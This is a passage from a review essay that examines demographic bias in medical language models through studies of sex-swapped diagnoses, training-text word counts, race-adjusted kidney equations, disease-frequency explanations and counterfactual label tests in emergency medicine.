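A skewed set of teaching cases could mislead medical students, but the third premise also covers diagnosis. To test diagnosis, Krieger and colleagues used their 50 sex-swapped hospital notes and recorded where the correct diagnosis ranked in GPT-4o's list of ten.

Changing the patient's sex made a statistically significant difference for 11 of the 50 notes (22%). GPT-4o ranked the correct diagnosis lower for the woman in eight of them and lower for the man in three. The largest difference was for an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery, which had an average rank of 9.11 for the woman and 6.23 for the man. The average ranks were 5.66 and 4.14 for a carotid artery disease note, and 2.75 and 2.02 for one type of heart attack.

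Most of the other gaps were smaller. Atrial fibrillation had an average rank of 1.25 for the woman and 1.05 for the man, so a doctor reading either list would nearly always see it first or second. Coronary artery disease, which the abstract names among the conditions that GPT-4o diagnosed less accurately in women, differed by 0.04 places. Some averages are above ten although the lists had only ten places, presumably because the researchers ranked a diagnosis below tenth when a list omitted it. A second type of heart attack averaged 10.91 for the woman and 10.47 for the man. The model's main problem in that case was that, for both sexes, it missed the heart attack or put it near the bottom.

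The direction is also less certain than the individual results. With 100 runs per version, the study could detect small differences within a note, but the balance between men and women depends on 11 notes. If each note were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would happen about 23% of the time. The notes came from one hospital's database, and Krieger and colleagues describe their results as a source of hypotheses rather than a settled finding.

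The three notes on which women did better all involved blood clots, two in the lungs (pulmonary embolisms) and one in a deep vein. Medical writing often links such clots to pregnancy and the contraceptive pill. A model that had learned those links might suggest a clot more readily when the patient is a woman. That would fit the argument well, but with only three notes it is a guess.

Krieger and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o was more likely to attribute women's symptoms to anxiety or panic disorder, a well-documented error by human doctors. In four of the 11 notes that showed a difference, it ranked those diagnoses higher for the woman. In the atrial fibrillation note, anxiety or panic had an average rank of 6.48 for the woman and 8.06 for the man. This shift fits a familiar stereotype, but the correct diagnosis still ranked far higher on both lists. The researchers suggest that the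 training text may often mention anxiety or stress near descriptions of women's heart symptoms, but they could not check this because they had no access to the text.

### Asking a model who is at higher risk

In a smaller study, *Uncovering bias and variability in how large language models attribute cardiovascular risk*, Chan and Kwek (2025) asked GPT-4o mini 30 short questions, three times each, in the style of a member of the public. Some questions described a patient without giving sex or race. In 4 of the 18 answers to these, the model assumed the patient was a man.

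Other questions compared two groups' risk, with and without an added factor such as smoking or diabetes. The model rated men at higher risk in the questions on body weight, diabetes and cholesterol, whether or not the factor was present. It also rated men at higher risk when the patients did not have depression, but rated men and women equally when they did. Chan and Kwek cite evidence that depression raises heart risk more in women, which the model did not mention. In comparisons by race, the model always rated the Black or South Asian patient at higher risk than the White patient.

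Many of these answers may be right. Men do have more heart disease than women at most ages, and Chan and Kwek acknowledge that heart risk differs between ethnic groups in population studies. They object that the model treated race as if it were a biological cause and left out income, housing and other social conditions. The test was also very small. Each comparison used one wording, and three runs of a question provide little more information than one because the researchers set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness. Chan and Kwek call the study a pilot, and it cannot show whether the model learned its answers from the cardiology literature.

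A model can also have a skewed picture of who gets heart disease and still estimate risk well. In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 to estimate the ten-year cardiovascular risk of 20,000 simulated patients, then fitted a simple formula to its answers. They tested the formula on 357,113 real people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Given two people with different outcomes, the formula ranked them correctly about 73.6% of the time, compared with 72.6% for a standard US risk calculator. GPT-4's training text evidently contained much sound cardiology, and the model could use it when given a patient's details, even though it tends to make the patients it invents male.

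### Counting words in training text

The second premise, that models learn these links from their training text, is the hardest to test because OpenAI and most other companies do not publish that text. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Cross-Care* by studying two families of small open models, Pythia and Mamba, that were trained only on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of English text.

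1. The researchers listed keywords for 89 diseases, six racial or ethnic groups and three gender groups.
2. A program counted how often a disease word appeared near a group word, within at most 250 tokens (words or pieces of words).
3. For each disease, the researchers ranked the groups by these counts.
4. They gave each model sentences stating that patients with a disease are usually from a certain group, in ten different wordings, and measured how probable the model found each sentence. This produced a second ranking.
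5. They compared the two rankings with each other and with US health survey figures, which were available for only 15 of the diseases.

They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which checks whether both rankings put each possible pair of groups in the same order. Tau is (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs. Five groups make ten pairs, so if seven agree and three disagree, tau is (7 − 3) / 10, or 0.4. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings average about 0.

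The models' rankings had almost no relation to real disease frequency, with a tau near zero at every model size. For gender, the survey figures covered only men and women, so each disease could score only 1 or −1, and an average near zero means the models ranked the two correctly for about half of the diseases, no better than chance. Their rankings were usually closer to the word counts in the Pile, especially for gender. This pattern is expected if models repeat a field's written record, and it is hard to explain if they simply learn how common diseases are.

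However, the models' rankings were far from a complete match with the text. Larger models generally followed the Pile less closely in which gender they ranked first. For race, agreement on the top group was poor. The models ranked Hispanic patients second from last for almost every disease, while the text put Indigenous patients in that position for 86 of the 89. The match was no closer for diseases that the Pile mentioned more often, although a model should have had more chance to learn the links for those. The paper's summary overstates these results by describing the models' rankings as aligned with the text whatever the model's size.

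Some of the mismatch may come from the counting method. The program did not distinguish a White patient from a white blood cell, or a doctor from a patient. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024), which used a similar method, gives the example of a sentence about a man who discovered ovarian cancer, which would count as a link between ovarian cancer and men. The study searched RedPajama, a public collection built to resemble the training text of Meta's first Llama model, for 18 diseases. Among race words near a disease, 45.7% referred to Black people and 37.7% to White people. In the Pile, White was the most common group for 87 of 89 diseases. Two counts of broadly similar web text should not differ so much on which group is most common, so neither is a reliable guide to what a model learned about race. Gender words such as "he" and "woman" are less ambiguous, which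 may be why the gender results in *Cross-Care* look better.

Hansen and colleagues also compared their counts with cases that GPT-4 wrote in the 2024 study by Zack and colleagues, and they call the evidence mixed. The text somewhat over-represented Black patients with high blood pressure, and GPT-4 over-represented them much more. But Hispanic patients with tuberculosis were scarce in the text and too common in GPT-4's cases. One possible reason is that a model can link race to a disease through something else, such as poverty, even when the race and the disease don't often appear together.

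Men were the most mentioned gender for 59 of the 89 diseases in the Pile, and 56% of the gender words near diseases in RedPajama were male. This general lean towards men in English text could explain why models portray heart patients as male, even without any contribution from cardiologists' own writing, but it cannot explain why they portray psychiatric patients as female. Neither study grouped its diseases by specialty to see whether text on psychiatry leans towards women.

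The best support for the argument in *Cross-Care* may be an experiment in which Chen and colleagues gave larger open models the same kind of statement about American patients in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. The Llama and Mistral models favoured women in Chinese and men in French. The share of Americans with a disease who are women does not depend on the language of the question, so the difference must come from training. The researchers suspect the mix of texts in each language but have no full explanation. Later training also changed the models' preferences. Every further-trained version of Llama 2 70B leaned more towards women in English than the original did, and none came closer to real disease frequency.

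### Formulas that once adjusted for race

Medicine's race-adjusted formulas test more precisely than word counts whether models repeat the written record. Word counts give only a rough idea of what a model might have read, but the formulas use an exact number to adjust for a patient's race, and anyone can check whether a model's answers contain that number.

Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. A widely used 2009 equation multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. The adjustment made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than those of White patients with the same creatinine level. For example, an estimate of 55 would become 64, which is above the usual cut-off of 60 for reduced kidney function. This could delay the patient's referral to a specialist.

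In 2021 a working group led by the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation without race. According to *Enhancing end-stage renal disease outcome prediction*, one concern was that the earlier adjustment for race had no biological basis, and another was that it risked prolonging unequal care. Lung specialists had also used separate standards by race, and in 2023 the main European and American societies endorsed equations that leave race out. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, which traces these changes, notes that some researchers urged caution, because removing a variable that helps prediction could have unintended effects on the patients the change was meant to help.

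The old formulas remain in decades of papers, textbooks and websites. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked four commercial models nine questions, five times each. ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes recommended using race to estimate kidney function even when the question did not mention race. Race-based answers about lung capacity appeared only when the question named the patient's race. All four models also described nonexistent differences in skin thickness between Black and White people. Yet all of them correctly rejected the idea that White people have larger brains, and GPT-4 correctly said in every run that pain thresholds do not differ by race.

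The same model could repeat a discredited belief in one area of medicine and reject one in another. Omiye and colleagues suggest that feedback from human graders may have corrected some answers, particularly on sensitive subjects such as race and genetics, where online misinformation is well known. If graders were less likely to catch a technical error, such as an outdated kidney formula, a specialty's bias would depend on which errors the graders knew about as well as on the field's written record.

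Han and colleagues then measured the size of the kidney adjustment. They simulated 20,000 patients with random ages, sexes, creatinine levels and races (Black or White), and asked three models to estimate each patient's kidney function. They fitted these estimates to an equation of the same form as the medical one, which has a separate multiplier for being Black.

| Source | Multiplier for Black patients | Increase in the estimate |
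|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 1.159 | 15.9% |
| 2021 equation | none | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 22.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 0.8% |

GPT-4's multiplier is almost exactly that of the withdrawn equation. The model could hardly have got such a number except from text containing the equation or results calculated with it. Han and colleagues suggest that Claude's higher figure may reflect stronger racial bias, but it may instead come from MDRD, an older kidney equation whose multiplier was 1.212. Either way, these multipliers are better evidence for the second premise than any of the word counts. The researchers also found discredited racial adjustments in the models' estimates of lung function.

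Gemini's result shows that a model does not have to repeat the old rule. All three companies could draw on much the same public medical literature, which contains both the old equation and its replacement, but their models' increases were 23%, 15% and less than 1%. The difference must have come from the choice of texts and the later training. When researchers repeated Omiye's questions for *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases in large language models*, Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2 also gave no race-based answer about lung capacity, though some of its other answers had the earlier faults.

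Han's paper appeared in April 2026, but the three models date from 2023 and 2024, and none of these studies tested a newer one. Today's models are much more capable and were trained on more text written since the formulas changed. Whether they still adjust kidney estimates for race is an open question. A kidney clinic could check its own model in an afternoon by entering the same blood results for a Black and a White patient.

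### When the training text is secret

The main objection to the argument is that researchers are inferring a cause nobody has observed. They see that cardiology trials include too few women and that the heart patients GPT-4 makes up tend to be male, and they connect the two. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so they cannot show that cardiology's writing made up a meaningful part of it, or rule out that human graders introduced the bias later. Omiye and colleagues concede that without such information it is impossible to know why a model gets one question right and another wrong. The argument is also too hard to disprove, because a defender can point to the textbooks if the trials do not match a model's output, and to websites if the textbooks do not match either.

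The kidney equation shows that one kind of bias can be traced to its source without access to the training text. The number 1.159 is so specific that GPT-4's 1.153 is close enough to identify the equation as the source. The assumption that a heart patient is a man involves no such number, so sex bias in cardiology can't be traced in the same way.

Open models allow a more general answer, because researchers can train them on different texts and compare the results. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compares models trained on HC4, a collection of 89 billion tokens of healthcare text, with models trained on general web text. It examines how their tendency to prescribe opioid painkillers varied by patient group. The models trained on healthcare text overprescribed opioids for American Indian or Alaska Native patients and for Middle Eastern or North African patients, and underprescribed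 them for elderly people. The models trained on web text showed different patterns.

The experiment supports the claim that training text affects demographic bias, although the patterns also varied with the model's design. It is much less useful for predicting a bias from a specialty's record, because the researchers describe the patterns as often unpredictable. A cardiology department that knows women are underrepresented in heart trials has good reason to test its model on female patients, but it cannot predict the size of the bias from those trials, or even be sure of its direction.

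## The view that the skew follows real differences in disease frequency

Specialties treat different diseases, and many diseases are more common in one demographic group than in another. An accurate model should therefore associate different patients with each specialty, even if its training text were unbiased. On this view, a model that defaults to a woman for a rheumatology patient and a man for a cardiology patient reflects a real difference in who goes to those clinics.

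The underlying differences are real, and some are large. Keough's *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) cites US survey figures for depression of 10.4% among women and 5.5% among men. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) cites US studies in which women make up about 66% of people with rheumatoid arthritis, 76% of those with multiple sclerosis and 64% of those with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that mostly affects the lungs. Sarcoidosis also varies with ancestry. One US study in the review *Sarcoidosis Epidemiology* found 17.8 new cases a year per 100,000 Black people, compared with 8.1 for White, 4.3 for Hispanic and 3.2 for Asian people. Age matters in almost every field. For example, heart attacks are rare at 25 and common at 75.

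In its strong form, this view holds that the skew in the models' output matches real differences in disease frequency, and looks like bias only because researchers compare it with the wrong reference. Tsintsiper and colleagues used an even split between men and women as their reference, so a model whose output matched the real patient mix would have failed their test. In its weak form, the view holds that the skew exaggerates a real difference.

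Psychologists have a similar theory about human stereotypes, called the "kernel of truth". *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) explains it using the share of a group that has an attribute divided by the share of a comparison group that has it. About 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with less than 2% of people worldwide. The ratio is above 5, so people readily associate the Irish with red hair, although most don't have it. The researchers tested language models on the positions of US political parties and found that the models often exaggerated real differences, and did so more than human survey respondents.

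### Eighteen conditions and two reasoning models

If the strong form of this view is right, the patients a model invents should match real patients demographically. Docking and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Each model wrote 1,000 cases for each of 18 conditions, or 36,000 cases in all. The prompts specified a US population.

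The table below groups the conditions by specialty and gives the skews that researchers have reported for particular conditions, including earlier GPT-4 results from Zack and colleagues. "All three" means GPT-4, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

| Specialty | Conditions | Named skews |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | HIV/AIDS, syphilis, tuberculosis, hepatitis B, COVID-19, bacterial pneumonia | Too many Black patients with HIV and Asian patients with hepatitis B (GPT-4) |
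| Cardiology | High blood pressure, tricuspid endocarditis (a heart valve infection), takotsubo cardiomyopathy (sudden heart weakness, often after stress) | Too many Black patients with high blood pressure (all three) |
| Cancer care | Prostate cancer, colon cancer, multiple myeloma | Too many Black patients with prostate cancer (GPT-4) |
| Rheumatology | Lupus, rheumatoid arthritis | Too many Black patients with lupus (all three); too many women with rheumatoid arthritis (GPT-4) |
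| Pulmonology | Sarcoidosis | Too many Black patients (all three); too many women (GPT-4) |
| Neurology | Multiple sclerosis | Too many women (GPT-4) |
| Endocrinology | Type 2 diabetes | None |
| Obstetrics | Pre-eclampsia (dangerous high blood pressure in pregnancy) | Too many Black patients (all three) |

The excess of Black patients appears in six of the eight specialties. The list includes no psychiatric or skin conditions, and four specialties have only one condition each.

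The figures below, from Docking and colleagues, are percentage-point gaps from the real US patient mix. The median across the 18 conditions comes first, followed by the range in brackets.

| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
| White | −8.2 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +0.7) | −8.8 (−26 to +53) |
| Asian | −4.6 (−37 to 0) | −4.4 (−35 to +47) |
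| Women | −27 (−47 to +31) | −23 (−47 to +33) |

These results contradict the strong form of this view. At least one racial group was off by more than 20 points in 14 of the 18 conditions for o3-mini and in 16 for DeepSeek-R1. The gender mix was off by that much in 10 conditions for o3-mini and 12 for DeepSeek-R1.

Because a share must lie between 0% and 100%, DeepSeek-R1's largest excess, 81 points for Black patients, means that it made at least 81% of patients Black for a condition in which at most 19% of real patients are. Its largest shortfall, 63 points for White patients, means that White people were at least 63% of the real patients with some condition but at most 37% of the patients the model generated.

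The largest error for women, a shortfall of 47 percentage points, is a problem for the weak form too. For a shortfall that large, women must have been at least 47% of the real patients. Docking and colleagues also report that the models consistently overrepresented whichever gender was in the majority. If that holds for this condition, women were between 47% and 50% of its real patients but at most 3% of the model's. A real difference that small can hardly explain a nearly all-male set of cases.

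### Higher rates and larger shares

The researchers also read DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for 20 cases. It supported the choice of patient with phrases such as "more prevalent in", but included no figures. A model that uses only the direction of a difference in prevalence, and not its size, would choose the same group almost every time. That would explain why so many of the skews are close to the maximum, but 20 cases are too few to establish that DeepSeek-R1 works this way.

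The group with the highest rate of a disease can also differ from the group with the most patients. In the US figures above, Black people develop sarcoidosis at more than twice the rate of White people, but the country has more than four times as many White people, so White patients outnumber Black ones. Ahsan and colleagues put the Black share of US adults with sarcoidosis at about 38%. When they prompted OLMo, a small open model, for cases of the disease, 69% of the patients were Black. As in the example of red hair and the Irish, the model's cases came mostly from the group most characteristic of the disease rather than the largest group of patients.

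### GPT-4's earlier results

The two reasoning models overrepresented Black patients by medians of 44 and 31 points, compared with 15 for GPT-4 in the original study. Docking and colleagues took the GPT-4 figures from the published paper instead of rerunning the model, so the comparison is rough. Still, their prompts stated that the patients were American, which should have made the newer models more accurate.

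GPT-4's results for three diseases that are more common in women support the weak form of this view. Ahsan and colleagues listed these results and repeated two of the tests on OLMo.

| Condition | Women among US patients | Women among GPT-4's cases | Women among OLMo's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 66% | 97% | not reported |
| Sarcoidosis | 64% | 97% | 98% |
| Multiple sclerosis | 76% | 96% | 94% |

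The models got the direction of the skew right each time but did not reproduce its size. Women's real share of patients is 12 percentage points higher in multiple sclerosis than in sarcoidosis, yet both models wrote slightly fewer women for multiple sclerosis. The temperature setting cannot explain this, because at a temperature of 0.7 a model that had learned the US figures would write about 69% women for sarcoidosis and 84% for multiple sclerosis.

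Ahsan and colleagues also looked for the part of OLMo that determines the patient's sex. They took the internal values OLMo computed for the word "prostate" in a prompt about prostate cancer and inserted them where it was processing the name of another disease. When they scaled the values up, OLMo made every patient male. OLMo therefore seems to attach a sex to the name of a disease, and to do so in much the same way whether only one sex can have the disease or it is just more common in women.

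The strong form fits the evidence better for some cancers. *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology* notes that GPT-4's shares of Black patients with colon cancer and of Hispanic patients with colon and prostate cancer were close to the real figures. It also tested three chatbots and found no excess of Black or Hispanic patients in any cancer type. In *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, researchers had seven models write health records for 20 diseases. Pre-eclampsia and prostate cancer were the only two for which no model's sex ratio differed significantly from the real one, and those ratios are easy to match because each disease affects only one sex.

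Some models reversed the real majority for high blood pressure. Men are 42.4% of patients in China's national data, but they made up 79.2% of the cases from Ernie, the most skewed model in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*. Krieger and colleagues found that GPT-4 also reversed the majority for US patients. The small open models in *Cross-Care* did no better than chance at picking the more affected sex. The weak form of the view can explain why models overrepresent women with multiple sclerosis, but not why they reverse a majority. A general association between heart patients and men better explains the results for high blood pressure.

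### Why a model might answer "female" every time

Tsintsiper and colleagues rejected the disease-frequency view for psychiatry. They note that depression and generalised anxiety disorder are about 1.5 to 2 times as common in women as in men, and argue that a model that had learned those figures should sometimes answer "male". But all four models answered "female" every time.

If the ratio of women to men with a disease is 1.5 to 1, 60% of patients are women, and if it is 2 to 1, 67% are. A model whose probabilities match these frequencies would answer "female" that often at a temperature of 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds to 2.25 and 4, so the model would answer "female" 69% and 80% of the time.

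| Temperature | Calibrated model, ratio 1.5 to 1 | Calibrated model, ratio 2 to 1 | Model that always names the likelier sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60% | 67% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 97% | 100% |

The models produced the psychiatry results at a temperature of 0.5. Even if 80% of patients were female, a model answering in proportion to that ratio would say "female" ten times in a row only 11% of the time, and four such models would all do so about once in 7,500 attempts. Tsintsiper and colleagues are therefore right that the models' answers did not follow the real ratio, at least if the psychiatric vignettes described depression or anxiety.

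The conclusion that the answers cannot come from disease frequency is too strong. A model could have learned the exact ratio and still answer "female" every time, because naming the likelier sex is the most accurate strategy when it must choose one. That strategy is correct for 60% to 67% of patients, while answering in proportion to the ratio is correct for only 52% to 56%. Similarly, if 61% of heart attack patients are men, a model using this strategy would answer "male" for all of them.

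Models behave this way on simpler tasks. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. At a temperature of 1, it answered A in all 200 runs. When the researchers swapped the percentages, it switched to B. Yet when they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

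Jang and colleagues link the problem to instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In all three model families they compared, the tuned version matched the requested percentages less closely than the original. So a unanimous answer about psychiatry may come partly from this tuning, regardless of what the model learned about psychiatric patients.

The same problem affects case-writing tests, because a model usually writes each patient in a separate run and cannot balance one against the next. Telling the model what distribution to follow helps little. In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)* (2026), Xing and Gouliev instructed five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to assign race according to US disease figures, but the racial mix still differed significantly from those figures for all five models in all ten conditions. Retraining looks more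 promising. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reports that one to three hours of extra training on a graphics processor made models much better at following a stated distribution, although the method was not designed for medical cases.

### Asking for a percentage

A forced label shows at most which sex a model treats as more likely. The model could give the same answer whether it put the chance of a woman at 51% or 99%. A researcher could distinguish these cases by asking the model how many of 100 patients with the same symptoms would be women. For depression, an answer near 65 would support the strong form, an answer near 95 would support the weak form, and an answer near 50 would support neither. Tsintsiper and colleagues did not ask for a percentage.

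Keough's study of simulated psychiatric patients comes closer to this test. Four models, including the same GPT-4o mini that labelled every psychiatry case female, completed a depression questionnaire on behalf of patients from different groups. The questionnaire is scored from 0 to 24. Real US men average 2.50 and women 3.44, a gap of 0.94. The models' scores were about four points too high for both sexes, at roughly 6.57 and 7.41, but the gap of 0.84 was close to the real one. The margins of error are wide enough that the true gap could be somewhat larger or smaller, but nothing in these scores suggests that the models treat all psychiatric patients as women. The models did not reproduce the racial difference. Black adults really score 0.33 points higher than White adults on average, but the models scored them 0.14 points lower.

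Other evidence favours asking for numbers. On US opinion surveys, Jang and colleagues more than halved GPT-4o's error by asking for the whole distribution of answers instead of simulating one respondent at a time. Most general-purpose models in *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of behavioural science tasks, were also more accurate when they stated a distribution. In medicine, *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* compared a model with 553 clinicians. For a case of suspected pneumonia, the model's median estimate before testing was 72% and the clinicians' was 80%, compared with a reference probability of 25% to 42%.

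A stated percentage can still be wrong or unstable. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested what models know about the make-up of real populations and rated that knowledge "quite poor". *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) asked a small Llama model about diabetes risk, giving only the patient's sex. The model sometimes put women at lower risk than men and sometimes at higher risk. Researchers also can't simply read the answer off the model's internal word probabilities, because the chance of a word coming next is not the chance that a patient has a disease, a point made in the title of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*. A useful test would be to ask for the percentage in several wordings and check whether the answers agree.

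### When disease frequency is a good reason

Doctors are supposed to use disease frequency. They start from how common a disease is among people like the patient, then adjust for the symptoms and test results. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a woman and a man have the same symptoms, which are 20 times as common in people with depression as in people without it (a likelihood ratio of 20). The table shows the calculation using US frequencies, then for a hypothetical model that behaves as if 97% of people with depression were women.

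| Patient | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, real frequency | 10.4% | 70% |
| Man, real frequency | 5.5% | 54% |
| Woman, exaggerated frequency | 15.4% | 78% |
| Man, exaggerated frequency | 0.5% | 9% |

With the real frequencies, the man's estimate is lower, but depression is still more likely than not. Stronger evidence would narrow the gap. With a likelihood ratio of 200, the estimates would be 96% for the woman and 92% for the man. The exaggerated frequencies raise the woman's estimate by 8 points and lower the man's by 45, so almost all of the harm falls on the patient who does not fit the pattern.

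An accurate average can also harm such patients, especially if a department uses a cut-off. Men are about 61% of US heart attack patients. Suppose a man with certain symptoms has a 12% chance of a heart attack and a woman with the same symptoms has an 8% chance, which is roughly what that share implies if equal numbers of men and women are at risk. If the department tests everyone above 10%, it tests all of these men and none of these women, although 8 in 100 of the women are having a heart attack. The model's estimates are correct, but the cut-off makes a modest difference in risk decide who gets tested. For a cheap and harmless test, the department should set the cut-off low enough to include both groups.

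An average that is accurate for one country can also be wrong for another. *Incidence, prevalence, and mortality of sarcoidosis in England* covers more than 18,000 newly diagnosed patients, of whom 53% were men, 64% were White and 8% were Black. A model with accurate US figures would expect most sarcoidosis patients to be women and more than a third to be Black, so it could rank the disease too low for a White man in England with a persistent cough.

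## The view that the question asked matters more than the specialty

Another explanation, besides the written record and disease frequency, is that specialties require different kinds of decisions. On this view, models show little bias in decisions that follow rules and much more in open judgements, and specialties look different mainly because their doctors face different mixtures of the two. Rules largely settle whether a child in severe respiratory distress needs urgent care, but no test settles whether a patient with stomach pain should also see a psychologist, so doctors have to use judgement. Psychiatry would look more biased than most fields because so many of its diagnoses and treatments rest on judgement.

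If the question asked matters more than the specialty, bias should change with the question within one specialty, even though the patients and diseases stay the same, and the same question should produce much the same bias across specialties. The evidence for the first prediction is good, but the second is only partly right.

### Why uncertain cases leave more room for bias

Arithmetic supports this view. If a model doubled the odds of a particular recommendation whenever the patient was homeless, in every field and for every question, the effect on the patient would still depend on how clear the case was to begin with.

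| Probability of the recommendation without the label | Probability with the odds doubled | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 2 points |
| 20% | 33% | 13 points |
| 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| 80% | 89% | 9 points |
| 98% | 99% | 1 point |

A specialty whose questions mostly have clear answers could therefore look almost unbiased, even if the model's underlying bias were the same in every specialty. Adding clinical detail to a case should also reduce the bias, because detail usually pushes the probability of a given answer towards 0% or 100%.

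### One method in several fields

Mahmud Omar and Eyal Klang, researchers at the New York hospital system Mount Sinai, have run nearly the same test in several fields with different colleagues. They began with emergency medicine in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024). *Nature Medicine* published an enlarged version in April 2025, which Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) summarises. They also applied the test to a clinic for digestive diseases in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025), to acute pain in *LLM-Guided Pain Management* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025), and to a single complaint, dizziness, in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026).

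All of these studies use the counterfactual test with many labels. A language model wrote most of the cases, and doctors checked them. The control version of each case refers only to a "patient", and the other versions add a social label, such as "unhoused" (homeless), "high-income" or "Black transgender woman". The researchers compare the answers for each label with those for the control.

| Field | Cases | Labels | Models | Questions | Answers |
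|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency medicine, first version | 500 | 23 | 9 | 4 | 432,000 |
| Emergency medicine, enlarged version | 1,000 | 32 | 9 | 4 areas | more than 1.7 million |
| Gastroenterology | 100 | 33 | 10 | 4 | 136,000 |
| Acute pain | 1,000 | 33 | 10 | 10 | 3.4 million |
| Dizziness | 100 | 33 | 12 | 5, each asked ten times | 2,040,000 |

The dizziness study has fifteen times as many answers as the gastroenterology study, but both consist of 100 cases.

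### Emergency medicine, question by question

For each emergency case, the models had to answer four questions: whether it was urgent, which tests the patient needed, where treatment should take place (from home to intensive care), and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment.

To compare the questions, Omar and colleagues put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them for each label and measured how far each average was from the control's. The mean of these gaps is the model's bias score. On a yes-or-no question, a score of 5% means the share of "yes" answers differed from the control's by an average of 5 percentage points across the labels. The table gives the lowest, median and highest scores among the nine models in the first version of the study.

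| Question | Answer options | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the case urgent? | 2 | 0.7% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Which further tests? | 4 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Where should treatment take place? | 4 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Is a mental health assessment needed? | 2 | 2.2% | 9.5% | 25.0% |

All nine models scored highest on the mental health question. The specialty, patients and labels were the same for all four questions, so the specialty cannot have caused the difference in scores.

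The scoring makes the contrast look somewhat larger than it is. On a question with four options, moving a patient by one option counts only a third as much as changing a "no" to a "yes". But even tripling the median scores for tests and treatment would bring them only to 3.0% and 3.6%, well below 9.5%. The urgency question had two options, like the mental health question, and its scores were just as low as those for tests and treatment.

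A high starting rate may have limited how much the urgency scores could rise. Llama 3.1 70B's urgency score rose by 0.050, or 2.7%, for Black patients. Those figures imply a starting score of about 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 2, which would mean that the model already rated about 85% of the control patients urgent. A label could not raise that rate by much, so a small increase does not prove that the label had no effect on the model's ratings.

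The published examples show that the clinical facts sometimes mattered little. In one, a 45-year-old had lower back pain after lifting a heavy box. At least five of the nine models did not recommend a mental health assessment in the control version but did when the patient was described as gay or lesbian, bisexual, non-binary or transgender. Two doctors who reviewed such cases found no clinical reason for an assessment.

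Most models also changed their answer about the back pain when the label was "heterosexual", and they did so in four of the five published examples. Doctors rarely write down that a patient with back pain is heterosexual, so a model may treat any mention of sexuality as relevant to the case. Comparing a labelled case with an unlabelled control mixes the effect of having a label with the effect of the label's content. The content mattered too, because the models recommended assessments about 32% more often for lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender patients than for heterosexual ones.

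The 32% figure is hard to interpret. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, which summarises the enlarged study, puts the rate for these patients at six to seven times that of other groups. The two figures come from different sets of cases, but they would be consistent if "32%" meant percentage points. From a starting rate of 6%, a rise of 32 points gives 38%, about six times as high.

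Disease frequency may explain part of the difference. Omar and colleagues asked GPT-4o to justify its advice in 40 cases where it had recommended an assessment for a labelled patient but not for the control. In 30 of them, its justification cited the patient's social group, often as a sign of greater vulnerability to mental illness. Depression is more common in some of these groups, but that justifies only a modest increase in assessments, and the increases for some labels were very large. Social labels also had much less effect on the average model's answers about urgency, tests or treatment.

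Income affected a different question, which was whether patients needed more tests. Models recommended advanced imaging, such as CT and MRI scans, more often for high-income patients, and Mount Sinai reports that they more often advised no further testing for low-income patients. These differences were small in the first version of the study. The largest one mentioned in its text was a 7.4% rise in one model's testing score for high-income patients. A small difference in scans could still do more harm than a large one in mental health assessments, because doctors can miss a bleed or tumour without a scan.

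### Two later systems

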